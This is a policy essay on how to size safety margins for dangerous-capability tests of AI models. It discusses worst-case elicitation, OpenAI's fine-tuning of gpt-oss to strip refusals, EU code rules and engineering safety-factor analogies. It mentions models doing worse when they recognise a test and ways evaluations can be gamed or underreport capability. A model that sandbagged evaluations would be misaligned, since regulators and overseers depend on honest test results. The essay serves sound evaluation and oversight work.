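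The costs differ by domain, so a single margin would be wrong for most dangers. Raman and colleagues point out that physical defences against biological attack take longer and cost more than software patches, which is a reason to set the limit lower for biology. The evidence on biological attacks is also much poorer. Anterola and colleagues note that researchers can check a model of cybercrime against breach reports, but that almost no record exists of sophisticated biological attacks.

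Their provisional rule for biology would require action when simulations put the 90th percentile of a model's help to attackers above a set level, such as doubling the chance of success. Under the cost rule, this treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, although they don't estimate how bad either would be. Anthropic has used a similar level in trials where experts wrote protocols with and without the model. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, against a level of 2. Opus 4.5 was only 0.03 below the level, which leaves no room for a meaningful gain, and the trials were small and published without confidence intervals.

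G also depends on who does the testing. Suppose nobody will ever get more than 52% from the invented hacking model, whose red line is 60%. A careless team scores it at 35% and a careful team at 48%. With a fixed 20-point margin, the alert is set at 40% and only the careful team's score triggers it, so the developer is penalized for testing well. Suppose instead that each team's margin is the 95th percentile of G in its own record, which is 30 points for the careless team and 8 for the careful one. The alerts are then set at 30% and 52%, so the careless team has to add safeguards or test again, while the careful team can release the model. A margin that shrinks with proven testing skill therefore gives developers a reason to improve their tests, provided that somebody independent keeps the record.

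The distribution also shifts because newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones did. Regulators can give recent models more weight, but they then have fewer observations of the tail.

### Data that would narrow the estimates

The most useful evidence on G would come from retesting released models regularly. For each test, the developer would need to record the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the hours of expert work, so that others could estimate how the gain shrinks as effort rises. Some of the retests would have to cover weapons and hacking, and those would probably have to be done in private.

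Developers could report what safeguards cost to build and run, how many legitimate requests they block, and how long they delay a release. Estimating Lm requires evidence on how well safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues list gaps in this evidence, including how often vetting lets the wrong people through, how often attackers get around monitoring, and how well companies protect model parameters against theft. They expect that incident reports under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 could help. For biology, they call for experts to estimate separately how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, especially physical stages such as obtaining materials and spreading the agent.

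*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining such evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as new evidence arrives. One link might run from a benchmark score to the chance that a phishing campaign succeeds. The network would show how much each guess affects the result, but it would not supply missing data.

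Regulators could also check a margin against past results. If the margin really is the 95th percentile, no more than about one in 20 models released below the alert threshold should later prove able to cross the red line. Four such models out of 20 would be strong evidence that the margin is too narrow, because the chance of seeing four or more would be less than 2% if the margin were correct.

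## Could the law require worst-case testing instead of a fixed margin?

A large part of any safety margin covers ability that testers failed to draw out of a model. A law could instead require developers to draw out as much as the most capable realistic misuser could, then compare the result directly with the red line. The EU code already calls for much of this, and in 2025 OpenAI trained one of its own models to be dangerous before deciding whether to publish it. The results suggest that requiring worst-case testing would shrink the margin a rule needs but not remove it.

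### What the duty would contain

A statute would have to cover five things, because a gap in any of them lets a capable model score low.

- The developer tests a version of the model that does not refuse. Graders usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model trained to refuse can score zero on a subject it knows well.
- It fine-tunes that version on material relevant to the danger, such as practice hacking challenges.
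- It uses the best scaffold known for the task, with as many attempts and as much computing as an attacker could afford.
- It fixes a budget in advance, in money, computing and working days.
- Testers from outside the company repeat or extend the work.

Testers can always try one more technique, so the budget sets the point at which they have met the duty. The Frontier Model Forum says testers should match what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives.

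The "maximal capability evaluations" that the Forum says developers now run cover much of the list. Developers keep low-refusal versions of their models for testing and may fine-tune them further for the ability being tested. They simulate attackers ranging from amateurs who copy known tricks to experts who can strip out the safety training. When a model is only a small step beyond the last one, they may use earlier tests to estimate the gain from elicitation instead of repeating the work. The Forum describes the field as a whole, so outsiders can't tell which companies do all of this.

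Even after maximal testing, the industry's own guidance advises leaving "buffer room" for elicitation techniques that improve after release, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

### What Appendix 3 of the EU code demands

Signatories of the EU code have already accepted a version of this duty. Appendix 3, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must at least match the skill of the misusers in the company's risk scenarios, and must give the model the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with it. The appendix lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering and extra computing as example methods. Because the company writes its own scenarios, it could include only unskilled misusers and then argue that it need not fine-tune the model at all.

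Testing teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who look for bugs and refusals that lower scores. The code treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods, but it sets no budget for spending or computing power.

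A signatory must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an older one. A signatory that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule already ties the margin to the quality of the testing, though the code gives no figure.

Between full assessments, signatories can run lighter tests, for example after a set amount of training compute. This lowers costs because they don't have to fine-tune every saved version of a model for bioweapons work.

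Most developers have published little about how they elicit their models' capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the appendix. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their techniques, although OpenAI did not specify in its GPT-5 report which ones it had used in which tests. The paper's table has no entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Companies may do more than they report. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a later model, has appendices on its scaffolds, its prompts and how often the model refused or hit errors in hacking tests, which is the least an inspector would need.

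### OpenAI trains its own model to be dangerous

Before OpenAI published the parameters of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. OpenAI simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

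That is a generous budget compared with earlier rules. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Assuming an hour costs $2, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, about 24% of the run. Anthropic's 1% clause of 2023 would have limited the budget to about $42,000. The bottom of OpenAI's range is close to the 25% of training compute at which SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one.

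The team first trained the model to answer unsafe requests using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general ability. The team then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, on 264 practice challenges. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the team built training data to improve that skill.

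The comparison models were three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level. The biology tests used o3 without its refusals.

| Biology test | Expert score used as a mark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | about 20% | above |
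| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below, though above a second mark of 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | below, and below the median expert's 42% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | below |

The first row is the best argument for worst-case testing. The released model scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer, so no plausible alert threshold would have flagged it, but after fine-tuning it beat the experts.

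The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on three of the four tests. On the fourth, tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues scored it one point higher, but they tested a near-final version. In the model card, which used the released version, o3 scores higher, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points. A difference that small is noise. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests and found the fine-tuned model about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

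The training barely improved the model's hacking. On professional-level challenges, its new score was within the margin of error of its old one and three points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Choosing better among possible next steps, a different kind of fine-tuning and other techniques each added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues think the training helped little because the model had never refused these tasks and failed mainly through poor general skills, such as managing its time, which hacking training doesn't fix.

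They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. The number of attempts a test should allow therefore depends on which attack the rule covers.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and the company released it.

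### What the outside reviewers could not check

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. Reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and by its count OpenAI adopted eight and partly addressed a ninth. Some mattered a lot. OpenAI fixed an earlier version of the protocol test that had overestimated performance, then ran every model again. It also added the training data on protocol errors after METR asked for data closer to the test.

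METR was less satisfied about the red line. OpenAI told it that "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology existed, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. So outsiders can see that OpenAI tried hard to raise the score, but not what limit the score was supposed to stay under. The protocol test seemed to matter most, because o3 had already passed the expert mark on the three other biology tests OpenAI used at the time.

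The study also did not simulate the worst possible attacker. METR points out that a biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for legitimate purposes and publish the result, a case OpenAI had excluded from the study. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they understated what those models could do. That exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what the public could already do, which is the safer direction for an error.

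No developer appears to have published a study on this scale for an open-weight model of 2026. When Meta published the parameters of Code World Model, a coding model, it did not do this kind of fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It relied instead on the model being weaker than other open models. The assumption about expertise is doubtful, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which well-meaning people accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it.

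*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes the opposite view to Meta's. It would judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and so treat it as crossing a threshold at a lower "as-released" capability than a closed model. The lower threshold makes sense if the developer tests only the released version, but if the developer has already done the fine-tuning, it would count the gain from fine-tuning twice. The framework would assess closed models with their refusals and monitoring in place, which is too lenient if someone could plausibly steal the parameters.

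### How much of the margin a better test removes

The main attraction of worst-case testing is that it measures how much fine-tuning and better scaffolds can improve a model, while a fixed margin is a guess. Past gains on other models suggested that these methods might add anything from nothing to 80 points, but for gpt-oss in hacking they added less than about four. A rule with a fixed 20-point margin would have treated the model as much closer to the threshold than it was, whereas worst-case testing avoids restricting models that really are weak.

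But a test can only find gains that are available when it is run. In the last section's example, the unelicited gain had a median of 3x in training compute and a 95th percentile of 9.5x. Suppose the median combines 2x that better testers would have found at once (with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the logarithm) and 1.5x from techniques that appear later (with a standard deviation of 0.36). If the two are independent, the medians multiply and the variances add, which gives the original 3x and a standard deviation of about 0.7. A perfect test removes the first part, leaving a 95th percentile of 1.5 × e^(0.36 × 1.645), or about 2.7x. The margin would then shrink from 9.5x to 2.7x, but dropping it altogether would still be a mistake. This split is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

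Later techniques are a real worry because findings about elicitation quickly go out of date. Wallace and colleagues found that having the model answer many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its biology scores. But newer models did better with larger computing budgets in AISI's hacking tests, so a developer that had concluded in August 2025 that extra computing hardly matters would have been wrong about the next generation.

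The results also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI used its own best training software, which few companies could match. A weaker developer would find less capability even if it tried its hardest, so its models would look safer than OpenAI's because its testing was less effective.

The cost also falls unevenly. A million dollars is 1% of the cost of a $100 million model, but about a quarter of the cost of gpt-oss at the assumed rate, and each danger needs its own round of testing. The law would also oblige companies to build the most dangerous version of their model they can, a drawback that defenders of the idea seldom mention. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions, but anyone who stole one would avoid the expense of fine-tuning, so a statute would have to require strong security for such versions.

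Some models may also do worse when they recognise a test. Under the EU code, signatories must minimise that risk, but testers cannot rule it out with more effort. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), established methods cannot produce high-confidence estimates of worst-case risk. A law should therefore require a stated level of testing effort rather than proof that testers found the worst case, which no developer could honestly provide.

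| | Fixed margin | Worst-case testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | one ordinary test, plus the price of false alarms | high for each model and each danger, with fewer false alarms |
| Uncertainty left over | whether past gains predict this model's | later techniques and whatever the testers missed |
| Inspection | compare a score with a number | judge whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Gaming | pick a weak scaffold, and the margin absorbs some of the error | pick a weak scaffold and call it the best, and nothing absorbs the error |

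On the evidence so far, I favor the fixed margin because of the last row. A company that wants a low score cheats the same way under both rules, and only the fixed margin leaves some protection when the cheating succeeds.

### A margin that narrows with effort

The law could combine the two rules by setting a wide default margin and allowing a narrower one for developers who document stronger elicitation. US pesticide law works in a similar way, starting from a tenfold margin for children that regulators may reduce on reliable data. A template framework from METR (2025) similarly applies safety margins "based on uncertainty levels", though it attaches no numbers to the levels.

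Suppose the red line for the invented hacking test is again 60%, and a regulator recognises three levels of effort. The margins here are made up, but a real regulator would take them from retesting records for each level.

| Level | What the developer documents | Margin | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | the released model, ordinary prompts, a modest token cap | 30 points | 30% |
| Strong | no refusals, a tuned scaffold, ten attempts per task, as many tokens as an attacker could afford | 20 points | 40% |
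| Worst-case | all of that, plus fine-tuning on relevant data, a seven-figure budget and an outside team | 10 points | 50% |

Three companies now test their models. The first model scores 12% at the basic level, far below 30%, so its developer stops there and has spent almost nothing. The second scores 35%, which sets off the alert. It reaches 43% with strong elicitation, still over the threshold, and 48% with worst-case elicitation. Because 48% is under 50%, the developer can release it without the extra safeguards. The third model also scores 35% at the basic level, but it reaches 47% with strong elicitation and 58% with worst-case elicitation, so the alert stands.

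A fixed 20-point margin with basic testing would have allowed the release of both models that scored 35%, including the one two points from the red line. A fixed 30-point margin would have blocked both, and only the extra testing distinguishes the two models.

The developer can also add safeguards at any point instead of testing further. If safeguards cost $5 million and worst-case testing costs $1 million, the testing is worth paying for if the developer thinks the model has more than a 20% chance of passing. Companies with weak models would rarely need to spend the money, and companies with dangerous ones would often add the safeguards straight away. The highest score that any team obtains should count, whichever level of testing it came from, so that developers can't rely on a lower one.

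The weakness is that a company can get a threshold up to 20 points higher by claiming more effort than it made. If the developer of the third model fine-tunes it carelessly, gets 40% and files the result as worst-case, the model passes at 10 points below the top threshold.

### How a regulator could check the level

An inspector could start with the developer's records, comparing the claimed budget with computing bills, looking at the training data and counting refusals, which should be close to zero. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, strips the safeguards from a model and measures the difference in a consistent way, so an inspector could run a similar test and compare the results with the developer's. But the bills and the toolkit can only show that the developer did the work, not that it did the work well.

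Transcripts can help a regulator spot flawed tests. The EU code requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would miss the problem 59% of the time. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spoiled run, and the code lets it ask for more than five.

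The most direct check is to have an outside team try to raise the score. METR's 2024 standard is that another team should not be able to improve the score quickly and predictably, and this can be turned into a rule that an inspector can apply. The outside team gets ten working days with the developer's scaffold and the version of the model without refusals. If it raises the score by more than 5 points, the developer's elicitation is rated one level lower. For the third model, the outside team might raise the 40% score from careless elicitation to 47%. The result would then count as strong elicitation, which has an alert at 40%, and the model would fail. Both teams should use the same tasks and repeat their runs, since random error alone can move a score by 5 points.

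Regulators could not challenge every claim. Suppose they challenge one in four, a challenge always exposes a bluff, and a successful bluff saves $5 million in safeguards. Bluffing then becomes unprofitable when the fine exceeds $15 million, because the expected cost of a one-in-four chance of that fine equals the expected saving from a three-in-four chance of keeping $5 million. The EU's fixed maximum of €15 million is barely enough, although large companies can be fined up to 3% of turnover. Challenging half of all claims would lower the necessary fine to $5 million.

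The outside team must also be free to report what it finds. OpenAI's reviewers worked within limits set by the company. Under the EU code, outside evaluators can send details of their access and resources straight to the AI Office. After a model's release, independent evaluators also get free access to its least safeguarded version, and the company can normally delay their findings for no more than 30 business days.

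For an open-weight model, the challenge has to come before publication, since a later fine can't bring the parameters back.

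## How do building and pressure-vessel codes fix their factors of safety?

Engineers have long let designers use a smaller margin when they provide better evidence. This margin is the factor of safety, the load a part can bear divided by the load the rules let it carry. If a steel rod breaks at 10 tonnes and the rules let it carry 2, its factor of safety is 5. Designers usually start with the load the rod must carry, 2 tonnes in this case, then multiply it by 5 and order a rod that will hold at least 10.

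Anthropic's sixfold buffer had the same form. The hypothetical hacking test, with its alert at 40% and its red line at 60%, has a factor of 1.5, the same factor US law sets for aircraft structures. The aircraft factor dates from the 1930s and is still in force, unlike Anthropic's buffer.

### Boilers that burst

Manufacturers built high-pressure boilers before anyone properly understood how they failed, and for decades they learned mainly from accidents, according to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022). By 1890 the United States had about 100,000 boilers in service. The typical pressure had risen from 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 to 80 psi, and many owners raised it further to get more work out of their engines, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s,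 an average of at least one in every 500 each year.

In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, while it was in use during maintenance on a newer one. It shot up through three floors and the roof, and the building's collapse and the fire killed 58 people and injured 117. Before the disaster no state had a legal code for boilers, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Massachusetts then set up a five-man board to write one.

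ASME conceived a general code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as a book of 114 pages. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have since written parts of it into law. More than 800 volunteers maintain the code.

A law that cites one edition of a code can fall behind when the code is updated. ASME publishes a new edition of its pressure-vessel code every two years and lets manufacturers put its certification mark on new vessels only if they are built to the current edition. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, compared the 2007 and 2021 editions because federal pipeline rules still cited the 2007 one.

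### More evidence, less steel

The ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code limits stress to a metal's tensile strength, the stress at which it breaks, divided by a factor of safety. The factor was 5 before the Second World War, according to a history that Oak Ridge reprints, and the code committees cut it to 4 during the war to save steel. ASME cut it again to 3.5 in 1999, according to *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), a newsletter from the consultancy The Hendrix Group. A separate limit keeps the stress below two-thirds of the yield strength, the stress at which metal starts to deform permanently. The lower of the two limits applies.

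A research council supported the 1999 cut after reviewing improvements in boilers and pressure vessels since the early 1940s, including better steel, welding and inspection. But the review began because most other countries set no such factor on tensile strength, so their manufacturers could use thinner walls and undercut firms that followed ASME's code. The wartime cut had even less to do with safety. Code committees lower a factor when somebody wants cheaper vessels and the evidence allows it, so a record of safe service is not enough by itself.

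According to *Modernization of Pressure Vessel Design Codes ASME*, ASME issued Division 2, an alternative set of rules for vessels above 2,000 psi, in the 1960s and rewrote it in 2007 to reflect better knowledge of how vessels fail. The ordinary rules, Division 1, give no detailed method for combining different stresses and rely on the factor of safety to cover much of what the designer has not calculated. Division 2 requires the designer to analyze specified combinations of loads, such as pressure together with wind.

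Since 2017 Division 2 has had two classes of vessel, Class 1 with a factor on tensile strength of 3.0 and Class 2 with a factor of 2.4, according to an abstract on ScienceGate, an index of research papers. Vessels designed to the lower factor require more scrutiny. A qualified engineer must certify the design specification for every Class 2 vessel, but for a Class 1 vessel only when the specification includes the data for a fatigue analysis, which checks for cracks from repeated loading.

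The table shows how the factors affect a hypothetical drum with a radius of 30 inches that must hold 200 psi, made of steel that yields at 38,000 psi and breaks at 70,000. The stress in a thin wall is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. The table ignores welds and corrosion and limits stress to two-thirds of the yield strength throughout.

| Rules | Factor on tensile strength | Allowed stress (psi) | Wall needed (inches) |
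|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 5 | 14,000 | 0.43 |
| From the 1940s to 1999 | 4 | 17,500 | 0.34 |
| Division 1 since 1999 | 3.5 | 20,000 | 0.30 |
| Division 2, Class 1 | 3.0 | 23,300 | 0.26 |
| Division 2, Class 2 | 2.4 | 25,300 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the yield limit sets the allowable stress, since 70,000 psi divided by 2.4 would have allowed 29,200 psi. A designer who does the extra analysis uses a fifth less steel than under Division 1. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) reviewed burst tests and failure data, and its results led to proposals for several levels of design margin in Division 2, from 3.0 down to 1.8, each with its own design and construction requirements. These levels resemble the three levels of testing effort in the last section.

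### No factor for skipping the test

Some specifications require a larger factor of safety for parts that do not go through qualification testing. The *Mechanical Specification* from Sandia, a US national laboratory, sets a factor of 1.5 for metal parts that are tested this way and 2.0 for those that are not. For bonded joints, the factors are 1.73 with testing and 2.30 without.

Some of NASA's structural engineers think it is dangerous to use a larger factor of safety instead of testing. A larger factor cannot make up for a misunderstanding of how load travels through a structure. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces how 2.0 became an informal rule for untested spacecraft parts. One early use covered only modifications to military payloads that had already passed their tests, but the practice then spread to structures that nobody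 had tested. A later NASA programme's requirements state that no "analysis-only" factor removes the need for testing.

Europe's space standard, ECSS (2008), similarly says that factors of safety cover stated uncertainties, such as variation in materials and manufacturing, "but not a lack of engineering effort".

This is a good argument against one part of the tiered rule for AI, the invented "basic" level, whose 30-point margin is a no-test factor. The plain scaffold that GPT-6 Astra used on ARC-AGI-3 lowered its score by as much as 80 points, far more than that margin would cover. A wide default margin is safe only if the law also sets a minimum standard of elicitation, such as checking that the scaffold does not discard the model's reasoning.

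### Separate factors for separate uncertainties

Structural codes for buildings once applied a single factor of safety to all the loads on a steel member, regardless of how well engineers could predict each one. Engineers can easily calculate the dead load, which is the weight of the building itself, from the drawings, but the live load of people, furniture and stored goods changes from day to day.

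The older rule multiplied the total load by 1.67, so a steel member in tension with a dead load of 1 tonne and a live load of 3 tonnes needed a strength of 1.67 × (1 + 3) = 6.68 tonnes. The newer rule multiplies the dead load by 1.2 and the live load by 1.6, then counts only 0.9 of the member's nominal strength in case the steel is weaker than specified. The same member needs a nominal strength of (1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 3) / 0.9 = 6.67 tonnes.

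The two rules agree almost exactly at this ratio and diverge at others. In the table the total load is always 4 tonnes.

| Dead load | Live load | Strength needed, older rule | Strength needed, newer rule | Newer rule as a single factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6.68 | 6.22 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.68 | 5.78 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.68 | 6.22 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.68 | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 4 | 6.68 | 7.11 | 1.78 |

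When the dead load (the building's own weight) is three-quarters of the total, the newer rule requires 13% less strength than the older one. When the entire load is live load, it requires 6% more. A separate provision applies a factor of 1.4 to the dead load when there is no live load.

The factors come from a study at the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues, 1980) set out load factors tied to a target level of reliability, for use with all the common building materials. *Probability Based Load Criteria* (Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues, 1982) explains that this required choosing a method of calculating reliability and collecting statistics. In a later account of the study, NIST says the writers of any such code must answer the question "How safe is safe enough?"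 on behalf of society.

Engineers measure reliability with an index, β. In a common version, β = ln(R/Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²), where R is the average strength, Q is the average load, and each V is the scatter of that quantity as a fraction of its average. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. It typically runs from 2 to 6, and each extra unit cuts the probability of failure very roughly tenfold, according to *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, an article for steel designers.

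Suppose the target reliability index is 3, strength varies by 13% and load by 20%. The combined scatter is about 24%, so the average strength must be e^(3 × 0.24), or about 2.05, times the average load. If better quality control cuts the scatter in strength to 5%, the required ratio falls to 1.86, so the formula itself allows a smaller margin when the evidence is better.

The same formula shows how much less testers know about AI than engineers know about steel. In the worked example of unelicited gains, the median gain was 3x and the scatter was 0.7, about three times that of the steel member. A target of 3 would require a margin of 3 × e^(3 × 0.7), or about 24x in training compute.

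The developers of the new steel rules set their target by calculating the reliability index β for existing designs, then calibrated the new factors to match. The accepted level of safety therefore came largely from past practice, which was reasonable because existing buildings rarely failed. AI regulators have no comparable stock of accepted designs, so they would have to choose a tolerated level of risk or set the margin according to how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

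An AI rule could still borrow the idea of separate factors. METR's protocol already treats random error and later gains separately. A regulator could set a small allowance for random error, which testers can measure well, and a large one for future scaffolds. It could then reduce either one only when a developer brings evidence for it.

### Why 1.5 has lasted for aircraft

Aircraft designers first work out the limit load, the greatest load they expect an aircraft to meet in service. US regulations then require the structure to bear 1.5 times that load. The Army Air Corps adopted the figure in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a general design requirement in 1934.

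Modlin and Zipay's *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (2014) reports that the 1.5 figure had no statistical basis when it was adopted. Engineers had noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were already flying safely.

The number has survived partly because its main purpose is to cover loads above the limit, which pilots and storms still occasionally produce and better computers cannot eliminate. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost an engine and fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The people on board felt forces of up to 5g, and the aircraft survived. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji after meeting turbulence far beyond its design limit.

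Lowering the factor also saves less weight than people expect. Zipay and colleagues estimate that going from 1.5 to 1.4 would cut structural weight by 4%, and going to 1.25 would cut it by 10.5%. They suggest cheaper ways to save weight, such as tighter manufacturing tolerances. In their simple model of the risk, loads follow a bell curve and every airframe fails at exactly its rated strength. If the limit load is three standard deviations out, about 3 loads in a million exceed the strength at a factor of 1.5 and 13 in a million at 1.4, so the 4% weight saving would make failure about four times as likely.

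The factor has probably also lasted because engineers recalculate the limit load it multiplies for each aircraft. The limit load for a modern airliner comes from far better data than designers had in 1934, so the 1.5 did not have to change. Anthropic's 6x was not based on a comparable measurement. If a rule required, say, 1.5 times the largest gain in a developer's own retesting record, the margin would update with the record, without a change to the rule.

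A safety factor can be adopted without the conditions that originally came with it. An Air Force laboratory chose a factor of 1.4 on ultimate strength for the booster of the X-20 spaceplane, along with a factor of 1.1 on yield strength. NASA's programmes adopted the 1.4 but accepted a yield factor of 1.0. To make up for the lower factor on ultimate strength, NASA added safeguards such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit loads. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Space Flight Hardware* (1996) sets minimum factors but allows a project to use lower ones if an engineering risk assessment justifies them. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* argues for separate factors for load and resistance, as in building codes.

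### Is an AI model enough like a boiler?

Engineers who work on software have compared it to steam technology for decades. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, argued in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software" that the early history of steam holds lessons for software. Memex's *Steam coming out of your subroutines?* quotes her argument with approval, and IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) carried her article. Yodaiken (2005), in *Why programs fail and get hacked*, repeats a remark he first posted in 1995, that software was still at the stage of steam boilers before safety equipment. He quotes an account of an explosion at Greenwich in 1803, when the boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

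Writers on AI have mostly borrowed the levels of risk that other industries tolerate, as Papadatos does with aviation. Few, if any, appear to have examined whether a factor of safety would carry over to AI. A factor of safety depends on five conditions that hold fairly well for pressure vessels.

**Repeated destructive tests.** AI testing half meets this condition. Engineers can burst a vessel and build another. AI testers can repeat their tests more easily, attacking a model thousands of times, because copying it costs almost nothing. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss to be dangerous was the nearest thing to a test to destruction. But if a vessel holds at 900 psi and bursts at 1,000, engineers know its strength lies between those pressures, whereas a failed task doesn't set an upper bound on what a model can do. Testers also can't stage the catastrophe itself.

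ASME's code is meant to prevent eight known kinds of failure, from brittle fracture to fatigue in corrosive conditions. The EU code names four main risks for AI, including hacking, where the steps of an attack are fairly well understood, and loss of control, where the possible routes are much less so. Oak Ridge notes that a vessel that meets the boiler code has no guaranteed minimum margin under loads worse than those it was designed for. Similarly, an AI margin gives no protection against a danger that no test covers.

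The analogy between AI models and the materials covered by these codes mostly fails on stability. A grade of steel has a specified minimum strength, which it loses slowly through corrosion or cracks that inspectors can measure. A model's parameters don't corrode, but what people can do with them may jump when someone publishes a better scaffold. Each new model is also, in effect, a new material, so tests on its predecessor count for less.

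The boiler code's treatment of corrosion is more useful to AI regulators than its factor of 3.5, which applies to the strength of new metal. Designers make the wall thicker at the start to allow for the metal it will lose in service. Even after a century of experience, ASME's code sets no general figure for this allowance and leaves the user to specify it. Once the vessel is in service, separate inspection standards replace the code's rules. An AI law might likewise set a number for the capabilities that testers miss at the time of testing and make developers justify their own allowance for later gains, with retests in place of inspections.

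Wind does not seek out a building's weakest joint the way hackers look for a weakness in a system, trying until something works. But engineering loads do change, because people change how they use things. Boiler owners turned up the pressure. The US Air Force's B-47 bomber grew from 125,000 pounds to 206,700 between its first and last main production models, and crews trained at low altitude, where turbulence is worse. According to AFGROW, a site on fatigue and cracking in aircraft, these changes markedly altered the loads on the fleet, and the Air Force's structural integrity programme began with the B-47.

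The Air Force owned every B-47, so it could inspect the fleet and change how crews flew. A developer has similar control over a closed model but not over an open-weight one, so user adaptation is a stronger objection to a fixed margin for open-weight models than for closed ones.

American engineers had decades of boiler failure records, with more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s alone. For AI, there is no confirmed case of a model being cleared when it had in fact crossed a capability threshold. Even if regulators retested 20 cleared models and found that none had crossed, the true rate could still be as high as 14% with 95% confidence. Nobody should want a record like the boiler one for AI, because most boiler explosions killed few people and engineers could learn from them one at a time, whereas the red lines for AI mark abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe at the first failure.

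### Early codes had little data too

A supporter of fixed margins can reply that engineers set safety factors before they had good statistics. Nobody could justify the factor of 1.5 for aircraft when the Air Corps adopted it, and the boiler factor fell from 5 to 4 because of a steel shortage rather than a study of failures. On this view, regulators should pick a cautious number for AI now and correct it later.

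The history shows that a safety factor can be useful before anyone can justify its exact size, and that later corrections can loosen or tighten the margin. New data on metals at high temperatures has sometimes led the code committees to cut the allowed stress significantly. Corrections also take time to reach the law. When ASME first offered the factor of 3.5 through an interim route in 1998, some jurisdictions were reluctant to accept it or had no quick way to adopt it.

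But the engineers of 1930 did have evidence from aircraft that flew safely. The AI equivalent is the models already in public use without a catastrophe, and the EU code's reference models draw on the same kind of evidence. Such evidence supports a model that stays within past experience, but it is little help in judging how far beyond that experience the next model can safely go.

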